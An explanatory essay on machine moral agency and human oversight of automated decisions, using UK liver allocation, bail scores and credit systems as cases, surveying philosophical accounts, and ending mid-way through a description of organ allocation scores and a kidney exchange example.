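# Can AI be a moral agent? Machine decisions without human oversight in transplant medicine, law and finance

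## What does it mean for a machine to decide on its own?

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to reach conclusions that affect people, with or without a person reviewing each case. Transplant services use it to rank patients for donated organs, courts use it to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and banks use it to grant credit, freeze accounts and place trades. Philosophers and lawyers ask whether such a system could be a moral agent, and who is responsible for the harm it causes. Most systems now in use are formulas or statistical predictors, and few are language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which are trained on text and answer in text.

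In the UK, software helps allocate donated livers. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs, sets out who is offered a liver when an adult dies in intensive care and the liver is fit to donate. Patients who will soon die without a transplant come first, followed by several smaller groups. If none of them takes the liver, software draws at random between two lists of less urgent patients, with a 90% chance of picking the larger one, for people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. It then ranks the patients on that list by a score that estimates how much each would gain from this particular liver. If two patients tie to five decimal places, the one with the lower registration number goes first. Staff offer the liver to the transplant centre of the top patient, where the surgeon has 45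 minutes to accept or decline and may accept only for that patient.

Under the National Liver Offering Scheme, software picks the patient to be offered a liver, and policy makes the surgeon responsible for accepting it. Surgeons do decline some offers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, staff made 9,915 offers to named patients between March 2018 and September 2025, with a median of two per donor and a maximum of 18, so a liver often goes past the first name on the list. But the surgeon cannot choose a different patient on the same ward. People chose the software's goal years before it was used. A working group began in 2013 to look for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival after registration, and in 2014 it recommended ranking patients by expected benefit. For eight days in September 2019,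 however, part of the result was unintended, because "an unexpected and untested change" to the software altered how many patients appeared as candidates.

### Causing, deciding and being responsible

Asking "Who decided?" conflates three questions about the software: whether it caused the outcome, whether it decided the outcome, and whether it is responsible for the outcome.

Causation is the easiest to establish. The software caused the outcome if a different output would have sent the liver to someone else. By that test, the registration number can also cause an outcome, and so could the 2019 fault, although neither involves any judgement about the patient.

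The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes a system that makes a decision from one that applies a decision its owner has already made. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives an example of each. One business settles in advance which payment cards it accepts, and its system rejects the others. The owner made that decision. On a lettings platform, the system weighs a person's rental history, payment behaviour and ratings from past landlords, and then blocks the lease. ICO counts that as a decision by the system, because the system has evaluated someone. The liver software resembles both. People wrote its procedure in advance, but the procedure evaluates 16 facts about each patient and six about the donor, and no one knows the order of patients until a donor appears. Calling the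 result a decision in this sense does not imply that the system understands or intends anything.

A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible for them. A moral patient, in a sense unrelated to medicine, is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Most adults are both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives simple animals as an example of patients that are not agents, because they can feel pain but cannot make justified choices.

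The same article distinguishes two meanings of "autonomous" that are often confused. Engineers call a system more autonomous the less human control it needs to run. Philosophers use the word for the kind of self-government on which responsibility and personhood rest. A machine can run without any human control and still lack this self-government, so the absence of a supervisor does not show that the machine is responsible for its decisions. If no person seems fairly to blame either, philosophers call the situation a responsibility gap.

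"Artificial moral agent" is ambiguous in a similar way. A short reference entry, *artificial moral agents*, describes a weak sense, in which a system's behavior meets ethical criteria because its designers built it to, though the system doesn't understand those criteria. In the strong sense, the system would understand ethics, make its own moral decisions and be responsible for them. The liver software plausibly qualifies in the weak sense, since it applies a standard that people chose on moral grounds, but this doesn't show whether it qualifies in the strong sense.

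### Degrees of human involvement

People can take part in a machine's decision to different degrees. The table gives an example of each level of involvement from each field, though not every hospital, court or bank uses them all.

| Degree | Transplantation | Courts and public offices | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision support**: the system informs or recommends, and a person decides | A surgeon looks at a risk estimate for a donor organ before choosing a recipient | A judge reads a risk score before ruling on bail | A loan officer reads a credit score along with the rest of the application |
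| **Human in the loop**: a person must approve each decision before it takes effect | A surgeon accepts the liver for the named patient | An official signs each penalty that the software proposes | A manager signs each loan that the software proposes |
| **Human on the loop**: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene | A committee reviews the ranking's results and adjusts it | Penalty notices go out unless a supervisor stops them | A program places trades while a trader watches and can halt it |
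| **Fully automated**: the decision takes effect with no person considering the case | Software draws between two waiting lists | Software issues a fine that no official has read | Software refuses an online credit application |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop" by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no decision is made, whereas with a human on the loop, the decision goes ahead unless the person redirects it. A bank officer who must approve a payment within an hour is therefore in the loop, while one who has an hour to veto it is on the loop, even if both see the same screen. A transplant surgeon is in the loop because no liver is transplanted until a surgeon accepts it.

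Baum and Laux also divide on-the-loop supervision by timing. A person may watch in real time, review results periodically, or set limits in advance and revise them later. NHS Blood and Transplant carried out a periodic review of this kind in May 2023. Its statistical analysis had found that being in hospital was a significant factor for patients without cancer, and after discussion in the scheme's committees the service set that factor to zero. The change affected later rankings but could not help patients passed over in earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "over the loop", for this more distant supervision, in which people set objectives and review overall performance, and warns that it detects harm to individuals late.

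Whether a machine decides on its own also depends on which decision one is counting. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but brakes by itself in an emergency. In liver allocation, too, a human is in the loop for only some decisions. A surgeon is in the loop for the transplant, but the choice of which patient is named on the offer is automated, and a committee reviews the method from time to time. When a donor has died after the heart stopped, rather than by brain death, the service offers the liver to a centre, and the doctors there choose the recipient.

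An organisation's label for its software does not settle whether the software decides on its own. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, a summary for lawyers, reports the regulator's finding that many employers described their recruitment software as decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement. This shows that listing a person in a process is weak evidence that the person decides anything, though the finding comes from hiring and does not establish how common the problem is in hospitals or banks.

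### Four kinds of system

We can tell from the degree of human involvement when a person can act, but to know who chose the standard that the system applies, we need to look at how people built it.

In a fixed formula, people choose the goal, the facts that count and how much each one counts. In the UK's queue for donor hearts, for example, children came behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over until this month. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December that urgent children would move ahead of adults for suitable adult hearts from the following week. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *Paediatric Heart Allocation FTWG Report* (2025), a working group had already considered whether the public would want children to come first and whether the law lets an allocation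 system use age. Anyone can read a rule like this and find out who wrote it. But urgent children had been waiting up to five times as long as urgent adults, and the order of a queue can produce a gap like that without any committee choosing it.

The builders of a statistical predictor, by contrast, let a calculation set the weights. They choose past records, a list of facts that might matter, and a target variable, which is the quantity the system should predict. The calculation then finds the weights that best fit the records. The target variable may not be what users care about, often because nobody has recorded that.

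Mehew, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, built an index to predict whether a donor's liver would go unused. They took the records of 6,161 donors whose livers were offered between 2016 and 2020, tested 25 facts about each donor, and kept those that improved the prediction. A surgeon would rather know whether a liver would have worked, but no one can observe that for a liver that was never transplanted. As Mehew and colleagues point out, the index therefore captures how risky a liver looks to surgeons.

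The weights need care for the same reason. Among brain-dead donors, those with blood group AB had about four times the odds of non-use of those with group O, probably because an AB liver normally suits only AB recipients, who are few. The organ itself may be sound. Nobody chose the weight for group AB, and anyone who took the index for a measure of quality would underrate good livers. Mehew and colleagues propose the index for research, not for deciding who gets an organ, but a bail score or a credit score can go wrong in the same way.

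A predictor produces a probability, but people choose the threshold above which a risk is too high for bail or a loan. In doing so, they decide which mistakes the institution would rather make, such as releasing people who go on to offend or detaining people who would not have. They cannot derive that decision from past data, however much they have.

Predictors also differ in how easy they are to read. The liver index for brain-dead donors has about a dozen factors, which a doctor can look up in a table. ICO's *What is ADM?* mentions credit scores that use decision trees, branching series of questions that software derives from past data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the programmer of a neural network does not really know which patterns the system has used. Many deployed systems mix the types. In the UK liver scheme, for example, a committee set the goal, a statistical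 model supplied the weights, and people set the odds for a lottery.

With a language model, the human choices are further removed from the individual case. Its developers choose the training text and the kinds of answer to reward, and a user chooses the question. Training sets the model's internal weights, which may number in the billions. If a doctor asked such a model to choose between two patients, it would give an answer, but nobody would have specified how much age should count against waiting time or chosen a target variable such as years of life gained. Rewording the question might also change the answer.

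An AI agent is a language model that has tools, such as access to a payment system, and carries out a task over many steps. Engineers use the word "agent" without implying moral agency. A person sets the goal and the permissions, and the system works out the steps, including some the person may never have imagined. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human approval of each action on a long task "impossible by construction". That seems a little strong, since a bank could make its agent stop for a signature at every step, though it would then lose most of the benefit of using one. The realistic choices are to limit in advance what the agent may do, to monitor it, or to require approval only for actions above a certain value.

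### What transplantation, courts and finance have in common

The ICO's guidance includes refusals of credit, fines and access to medical treatment among decisions that can have serious effects on a person. In each case, an institution hands out something scarce or burdensome. Organs for transplant are in severe shortage. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) reports 4,602 transplants in the UK during the 2025/26 financial year, with 8,280 people on the active waiting list at the end of it. Courts and public offices hand out burdens, such as detention and fines. Credit is less scarce than organs, because a bank can usually lend more at a higher price, but a refusal can still lead to someone losing a home.

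In each field one person's claim competes with another's, but in one of two ways. A liver goes to one patient or another, so the system has to rank patients, and an error usually means that the wrong person got it. Bail and loans depend on a threshold. A judge could in principle release every defendant on the list, but weighs each defendant's claim against the safety of the public. A lender weighs the applicant's interest against its own losses and those of its other customers.

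Institutions tend to adopt rules when they handle many cases. Staff made more than 28,000 liver offers in the first ninety months of the UK scheme, and the policy calls for every centre to use the same criteria "in the interests of equity and justice". Doctors differ in how they use the discretion they keep. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Organ Utilisation Report* (2025) found that centres still vary in how often they decline organs that surgeons eventually transplant.

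People who are denied a liver transplant, their liberty or a loan can also reasonably ask why, and institutions with this much power over them owe an answer. If the decision came from a fixed formula, the institution can point to a rule that someone chose and can defend. With a statistical predictor, the reason may be a weight that nobody picked, produced by fitting the model to a stand-in for what mattered. A language model can write out reasons, but they may not match the process that produced its answer.

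## Can a machine be a moral agent?

The UK's liver software plausibly counts as an artificial moral agent in the weak sense, but philosophers disagree about what a machine would need to qualify in the strong sense. Many say it would need consciousness, others think responding to moral reasons is enough, and one influential account does not consider the machine's inner states. Most of these arguments predate the wide use of language models and concern "algorithms" or robots in general.

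### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds by how far ethics enters into their workings. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) calls this a dominant classification in the literature on AI. The lowest kind, the ethical impact agent, is any machine whose operation does good or harm, such as a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical concerns built into its design. Moor's examples include cash machines, which have to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent identifies the morally relevant information in a situation and works out what to do, much as a chess program gets a move from a position. A full ethical agent, such as an adult human, can do this too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something, such as a belief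 about a patient).

Moor recommended that engineers aim for explicit ethical agents. Véliz denies that anything can be an explicit ethical agent without being a full agent, arguing that nothing can identify an ethical problem and respond to it adequately without feelings.

Ranking machines on a single scale can also mislead. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write on machine morality, rate systems separately for autonomy and for sensitivity to ethical considerations. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity, while the reverse is true of MedEthEx, a program that teaches medical ethics. Letting a bank's software make payments unsupervised gives it more autonomy but doesn't make it any better at detecting when a payment would be wrong.

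### Free choice, knowledge and feeling

On the standard account, a moral agent needs a mind. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from the difference between acting and merely behaving. A dog acts, whereas a tree grows leaves without performing any act. Dogs are still not rational agents, because they cannot deliberate on reasons. The argument about machines then goes roughly as follows:

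1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards.
2. Only a being that freely chooses its acts and knows right from wrong is accountable.
3. Both of these capacities presuppose consciousness.
4. So a machine that is not conscious cannot be a moral agent.

Himma holds that someone chooses freely only if they are the direct cause of what they do. If someone else injects a person with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger, that person does not freely choose what they then do. To know right from wrong, an agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to warrant it, notice the facts that make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases.

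Nothing in that list mentions consciousness, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise. Himma supports it by observing that praise and punishment are rational only towards beings that can feel something like pride or shame. That seems right about punishment, but it might be pointless to scold a person who cannot feel shame even though they did something wrong. The argument therefore still needs a link between feeling and wrongdoing. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are part of the moral world but are not moral agents, because they do not form intentions to act.

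Véliz tries to supply the missing link with a thought experiment. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends, as people do, without feeling sympathy or guilt. It could do good and harm, but so can a hurricane. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent:

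1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, one has to value something.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. Algorithms, like moral zombies, feel nothing.
5. So neither algorithms nor moral zombies are moral agents.

If a robot offers to carry someone's shopping, Véliz says, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which has no desires and no idea what aching arms are like. It is carrying out an instruction. For a machine that feels nothing, values would be "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for their weight, which fairly describes the liver formula.

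Véliz's claim that you cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and can only program it one way or another, fits language models less well than older software. People give language models reasons in ordinary sentences, and the answers often change. Véliz could reply that the sentences are only further input and that nothing matters to the model. That may well be true, but the argument then rests almost entirely on the claim about feeling, and the rigidity of older software adds little support.

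Véliz also doubts that programmers could ever reproduce moral judgement. If they programmed a machine to avoid making people cry, as a stand-in for avoiding suffering, it would not vaccinate children. They could add an exception for vaccines, but the machine would still follow the stand-in and go wrong in the next case nobody had foreseen. The target variables in predictive systems are stand-ins too, and have the same problem. Developers can train a language model without writing out the exceptions, but the answers they reward are also a stand-in for good judgement.

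### Acting for moral reasons without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, keeps the demanding tests of the standard account but drops the requirement of consciousness, meaning what experiences feel like from the inside. A moral agent does need to have information available for memory and reasoning, which philosophers call access consciousness, but even a zombie, a hypothetical being without experiences, has that. Semler argues that four capacities a moral agent needs can each exist without experience.

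The first is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. People have many of these without feeling anything. For example, someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, even though holding that belief doesn't feel like anything.

A moral agent must also have moral concepts. The concept of pain is the hard case, and Semler concedes that a being without feelings would lack part of it. Such a being could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. A being that has concepts, and doesn't merely use the words, should be able to recombine them. If it can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, it should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary.

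Responsiveness to moral reasons, the third capacity, has three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would not. Aleks has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the short route, and be able to change course because of it. If the facts were different, the decision would be too. Emotions help people do this quickly, but fear and self-interest also mislead them, and people sometimes decide by calm reasoning.

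Moral understanding takes more than reaching the right answer, which somebody could do by following a rulebook. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities involved. These abilities, none of which obviously requires feeling, include following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

Véliz had anticipated part of this, arguing that people can sympathise with a woman in labour without having given birth, but need some experience of pain to work from. Semler replies that such extrapolation is less useful than it seems. People cannot tell from ordinary sadness what depression is like, and they understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of how the octopus feels.

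These examples do not settle the matter, because everyone in them has felt something. Semler acknowledges this and says the claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. The zombie does not help much either. It can do everything a person can by definition, so it does not show that engineers could build those abilities without feelings. Semler does show that Himma and Véliz need to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why adding a little first-hand experience of pain would make it enough.

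Psychopaths come closest to a real test of whether moral agency requires emotion, since many reason well but feel little remorse or sympathy. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion does not produce a moral agent. Semler suggests that they may instead be moral agents who behave badly, or that their trouble may come from poor self-control and planning. Because psychopaths differ from other people in several ways at once, their case cannot show which difference matters for moral agency.

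Semler says that cash machines and simple chatbots are not moral agents, and that there is "a long road ahead" before anything artificial qualifies.

### Judging a machine from the outside

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set aside the question of mental states and defend what they call "mind-less morality". They rely on the idea of a level of abstraction, which is the set of features that an observer takes into account. An owner might describe a car by its anti-theft device, a mechanic by its worn leather and replacement engine, and an insurer by its market value, and all three would be correct. Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent likewise depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it.

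At a given level, an agent is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and adaptable if its experience can change the rules by which it operates.

They illustrate this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it might face, with coloured beads inside for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After the game, the operator removes the beads the machine played if it lost, doubles them if it drew and quadruples them if it won.

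Someone who watches a single game does not see Menace learn. Over a long series of games, it improves until it never loses, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. But someone who can see into the boxes finds that Menace follows one fixed procedure and only the number of beads changes, so at this level it is not adaptable and does not count as an agent.

The argument about morality is short:

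1. An agent is a moral agent if it can act in ways that cause moral good or evil.
2. At suitable levels of abstraction, some software is an agent.
3. Some of that software can cause moral good or evil.
4. So some software is a moral agent, whatever its inner states.

Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two carers in a hospital through a security camera. Both gather information, choose between courses of action and improve their methods. One kills a patient and the other cures her. They argue that if you cannot tell which carer is the human, you should accept that both are moral agents.

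In their terms, an agent is accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, but responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. Oedipus was the source of his father's death but did not know whom he was killing. A search dog that finds a missing person has done good, though for the dog it was a game. When a machine causes harm, they suggest repairing, disconnecting or deleting it, without saying that it is to blame.

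Véliz rejects this separation, arguing that being a moral agent means being responsible for what one does. The dispute is partly about words. In ordinary English an accountable person owes others an answer, but Floridi and Sanders call a machine accountable without implying that it owes anyone anything. Their claim is close to the causal claim that the liver software's output made a difference, for better or worse. Someone could accept this and agree with Himma about everything else. Brey (2014) proposes a less loaded term, "moral factor", for anything in an arrangement of people and objects that has moral implications.

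A more damaging objection is that one can get any verdict by picking the right level. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts the user's view of a program with the designer's. If a fixed table controls the program, the designer can see that it is unlike a human, and the paper concludes that the program is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible. Floridi and Sanders reply that some levels are better than others, because we can compare how well each serves a purpose. They consider the user's level appropriate for software whose code is hidden from the user.

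That reply has the odd result that a company could make its product a moral agent by keeping the code secret, and end that status by publishing it. Floridi and Sanders could answer that human learning might also look like a fixed procedure to someone with a complete view of a brain. But nobody has such a view, whereas developers have a copy of their program. The developer's level is surely the better one for finding out who could have prevented a harm.

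### If a company can be responsible, why not a machine?

People routinely hold companies responsible for pollution or fraud, although few think that a company has feelings beyond those of its staff. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) uses this to argue that machines might be responsible too.

List begins with a definition. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are, which work like beliefs, and states that set goals, which work like desires. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. The argument then has two stages:

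1. Social scientists cannot explain what some organised groups do without treating them as intentional agents.
2. If we need to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it really has that property.
3. So we have provisional grounds for thinking that some groups are intentional agents.
4. Some AI systems can be intentional agents in the same sense.
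5. So if a group that is an intentional agent can become a responsible moral agent by meeting further conditions, an AI system might do so too.

The first premise covers firms and states, but not pedestrians who happen to be on a street or workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents. Intentional agency is not enough for responsibility. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit also require that the agent face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have control over which one it takes. A company can meet these conditions through its board, records and procedures. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argues that such a group can bear responsibility that does not reduce to its members' responsibility.

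The comparison between companies and machines is imperfect because a company, though not conscious as a group, consists of conscious people. When a board decides whether to close a dangerous factory, its members can feel the force of the reasons. A defender of the standard account can say that the company's moral agency comes from its members, but an AI system has no members who could provide it.

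Machines and companies also differ in where their goals come from. Designers choose or shape a machine's goals, so the machine is somewhat like a person whom someone else has secretly manipulated, whereas a company's members can revise its goals themselves. This difference is one of degree, since founders and laws constrain companies, and a machine's instructions might be so general that its designers settled little in advance.

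The parallel between groups and machines can also be used to argue that neither is morally responsible. List notes that the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä take this view of both robots and groups. Anyone who is sure that a machine cannot be responsible because it feels nothing has some reason to agree with them, and to treat talk of guilty companies as shorthand for guilty people. List's argument shows that the two cases are connected, but it does not settle which of our intuitions we should give up.

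List also concludes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made it a moral agent or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, objects that the first condition is too onerous and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. The liver scheme supports this objection, because its committees can test whether the software ranks patients as intended without requiring it to understand why.

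### Reasons, deference and design

Semler's account leaves open whether a machine's moral judgements could be its own. In the University of Leeds doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) treats this as the main obstacle to machine moral agency. Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must have intentional states, respond adequately to moral reasons, and be autonomous in the philosophical sense of governing itself, but does not have to be conscious.

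One argument against making consciousness a condition of moral agency is that people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. A natural reply is that people do know that other humans are conscious. Another is that a concept can have a condition that is hard to check, as when doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease. Gudmunsen therefore limits the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness may be indeterminate. This helps with the first reply more than the second, because if nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious, the sensible conclusion may be that nobody can tell whether it is a moral agent.

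Gudmunsen accepts that a machine could in principle respond to moral reasons, but such a machine would normally rely on moral deference, taking its moral judgements from somebody else. It would respond to moral reasons only because its makers had arranged this, and so would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. Gudmunsen concludes that no artificial agent is yet a moral agent. Some special designs might avoid the problem, but the more promising route is to let artificial organisms evolve in simulated environments, as humans evolved, until they respond to moral reasons that nobody gave them.

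Language models are a test of this view. They learn to discuss right and wrong from human writing, and developers then reward some answers over others, which looks like large-scale deference. But children also get their first moral views from other people, who reward and punish them. If adults are autonomous despite this, it is presumably because they can later examine what they learned and reject some of it. If so, the origin of a model's standards matters less than whether the model can revise them for good reasons. It is also not obvious why a standard that comes from natural selection, which nobody chooses, is more one's own than a standard that comes from a teacher.

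### Replacing the question

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe argued in 2020 that this debate has become confused and has little practical use. They would ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume responsible participants, instead of which conditions a machine must meet to be a moral agent. A hospital might ask whether software should be able to refuse a patient, or whether someone who complains is owed a conversation with a person. *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (Coeckelbergh, 2009) also focuses on how artificial agents appear and perform rather than on their inner life.

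Véliz finds proposals of this kind unsatisfying. People ask whether machines are moral agents because, if machines are not, someone else has to take responsibility for what they do. Wrongly attributing moral agency to a system could let the people who built or commissioned it escape blame.

Behdadi and Munthe's approach is most useful for deciding what to delegate, and much less useful for deciding whom to blame. A bank doesn't need a theory of consciousness to decide whether its software may approve loans, just as it doesn't need a theory of free will to set a new employee's spending limit. But to explain why a machine's apology seems empty, or to decide whether punishing it makes sense, we need to know whether it can understand or feel anything.

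### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

Some engineers and philosophers want to give machines the ability to make moral decisions. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the usual reasons for doing so are inadequate, while Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan defended the project in 2021. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten papers on the subject from 2017 to 2024. One openly favoured developing such machines, two clearly opposed it, and seven were neutral. One person selected the papers by following citations, so the count is a poor guide to what philosophers in general think.

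Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the claim, often made by supporters, that artificial moral agents are inevitable because machines already work in hospitals, courts and traffic. They emphasise safety instead. A machine can operate where lives are at stake without making moral decisions, as a lift does. Reiter and colleagues add that governments have redirected technologies before. Triage software and risk scores are also widespread, but they only make narrow predictions, so their spread does not show that anyone needs a machine that reasons about ethics.

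The opponents also point out that people disagree about which ethical theory to program. Formosa and Ryan answer that human decision-makers disagree too, and that we should judge the machines by the consequences of using them. This is a good reply when people broadly agree on which results are bad. But in organ allocation people disagree about the results themselves, such as whether a young patient's extra years should outweigh an older patient's longer wait, so measuring consequences would not resolve the disagreement.

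Reiter and colleagues report a concern that delegation may also create psychological distance between the people who delegate a decision and those whom it harms, even if the machine decides exactly as a human would. Gudmunsen, by contrast, wants artificial moral agents as thinkers in their own right. Humans share biases that they cannot easily detect by consulting more humans, and a being with a different moral outlook might expose some of them. A hospital, however, wants a system that reliably applies the hospital's chosen standards, and would have little use for one that had developed its own.

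### Three systems under each account

The verdicts below come from applying each account's criteria to three systems: the UK's liver formula, a credit score that a lender refits each year on new repayment records, and an AI agent. The agent is a hypothetical language model that buys supplies for a hospital, up to a monthly limit, with nobody approving each order. Each account's authors might dispute some of these verdicts.

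| Account | Liver formula | Credit score | AI agent with spending authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moor | Implicit ethical agent | Ethical impact agent, or implicit if the lender designed it to be fair | Possibly an explicit ethical agent |
| Himma | No | No | No, unless it is conscious |
| Véliz | No | No | No, unless it can feel |
| Semler | No | No | Open, and consciousness does not decide it |
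| Floridi and Sanders | Only if the observer cannot see the committee's work | Only if the observer cannot see the refitting | Yes to its user, doubtful to its developer |
| List | No | No | Probably an intentional agent, but moral agency requires more |
| Gudmunsen | No | No | Not unless its standards are its own |
| Behdadi and Munthe | Ask what it should rank | Ask what it should decide | Ask what it should be free to buy |

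The liver formula and the credit score fail nearly every test of moral agency, and would do so even if consciousness were not required. Neither has moral concepts or can take a new consideration into account. Saying that the formula wants to save lives would add nothing, since anyone who has the formula can already predict the ranking.

Only Floridi and Sanders would judge these two systems differently depending on what the observer can see. A surgeon who saw only the offers would find the liver software interactive, because it responds to each donor, and apparently autonomous, because of the random draw between lists. It would also seem to learn, because its rankings changed in 2023, but the committee members know that people made that change. An applicant might likewise think the credit-scoring system learns because the score changes each year, while the lender sees staff rerunning a calculation.

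The accounts disagree about the AI agent. Suppose it finds an email showing that the cheapest supplier faked its safety tests, so it orders from a more expensive one. On List's account, it makes sense to explain this by saying that the agent aims to get safe supplies and believes the cheapest supplier's are unsafe. Floridi and Sanders would count the agent as adaptable from the hospital's point of view, because the hospital sees its purchases change with what it has read. But its developer may see fixed weights and a growing text record, much like the matchboxes and their beads.

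Himma and Véliz would ask whether the agent is conscious or can feel, which no record of its purchases could establish. Gudmunsen would ask whether it cared about safety only because its developers had trained it to. For Semler, the email must have caused the agent to change the order, and the agent should also react correctly to a danger that nobody had described to it. The hospital could test some of this by removing the email and running the task again, or by replacing the faked tests with a harmless clerical error. If the agent still avoided the supplier, its stated concern for safety would not explain the choice.

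## How do computers choose who is offered an organ?

Transplant services use several kinds of software to allocate organs, and none of those described here is a language model. An urgency score ranks patients by how soon they are likely to die without a transplant. A composite score also counts other factors, such as how long patients are likely to survive afterwards. In kidney exchange, living donors give to strangers so that their own relatives receive a kidney in return, and a program searches for the best set of swaps. The UK's liver scheme ranks most adults by how much longer they are predicted to live with a particular liver than without a transplant.

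### Urgency scores and composite scores

Doctors in many countries rank liver patients with the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD. According to *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a German survey of medical staff, patients and students, the original version uses three blood tests. Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and the INR measures how slowly the blood clots. With bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and ln standing for the natural logarithm, the formula is:

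MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

A hypothetical patient with a bilirubin of 3, a creatinine of 1.2 and an INR of 1.5 has a MELD score of 17. If the creatinine doubles, the score rises to 24, and the patient moves ahead of everyone whose score is between the two. Statisticians set the weight of each measurement by fitting the formula to the records of past patients, so MELD is a statistical predictor, though a doctor can check any result with a calculator.

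The US still uses MELD-based scores for livers. If doctors think the calculated score understates a patient's need, they can ask for an exception. A national board of transplant doctors reviews these requests, according to *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* from HRSA, the government agency that oversees US transplantation. Most patients with an exception get a score tied to the median score of recent transplant recipients, a median that differs between donor hospitals. HRSA's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) announced the latest medians.

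An urgency score such as MELD does not measure how well a patient will do after the operation. After Germany adopted MELD in 2006, the average score at which patients received a liver through standard allocation rose from 25 to 34. Patients with scores above 30 are less likely to survive after a transplant. Overall survival after transplantation fell, and German doctors began to discuss whether expected benefit should count as well.

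A composite score combines several aims in one number. The US has used one for lungs since March 2023. When it started, a patient could get up to 25 points for urgency, 25 for expected survival after the transplant, 15 for traits that make a match hard to find, such as blood group or height, 25 for access (mostly for being a child), and 10 for how easily the lungs could reach the hospital. Statistical models predict urgency and survival, but people chose how many points each is worth. If their other points are equal, a patient with 20 points for urgency and 10 for survival ties with one who has 10 and 20, and nobody could tell from medical records whether they should tie. The US transplant network has planned similar scores for other organs, but it had not introduced one for livers by March 2026.

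### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to give one but has the wrong blood group or tissue type. Two such pairs can solve the problem by swapping donors. With hundreds of pairs, there are too many combinations to check by hand, so a computer program checks them. Staff record which donors could give to which patients, and a points system gives each possible transplant a weight based on factors such as how close the match is and how long the patient has waited. The program then picks the set of swaps with the greatest total weight, using each pair at most once.

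Suppose there are four pairs, A to D, and seven possible transplants. The weights are invented.

| Donor's pair | Patient's pair | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 9 |
| B | A | 8 |
| B | C | 5 |
| C | B | 6 |
| A | D | 5 |
| D | A | 6 |
| C | D | 7 |

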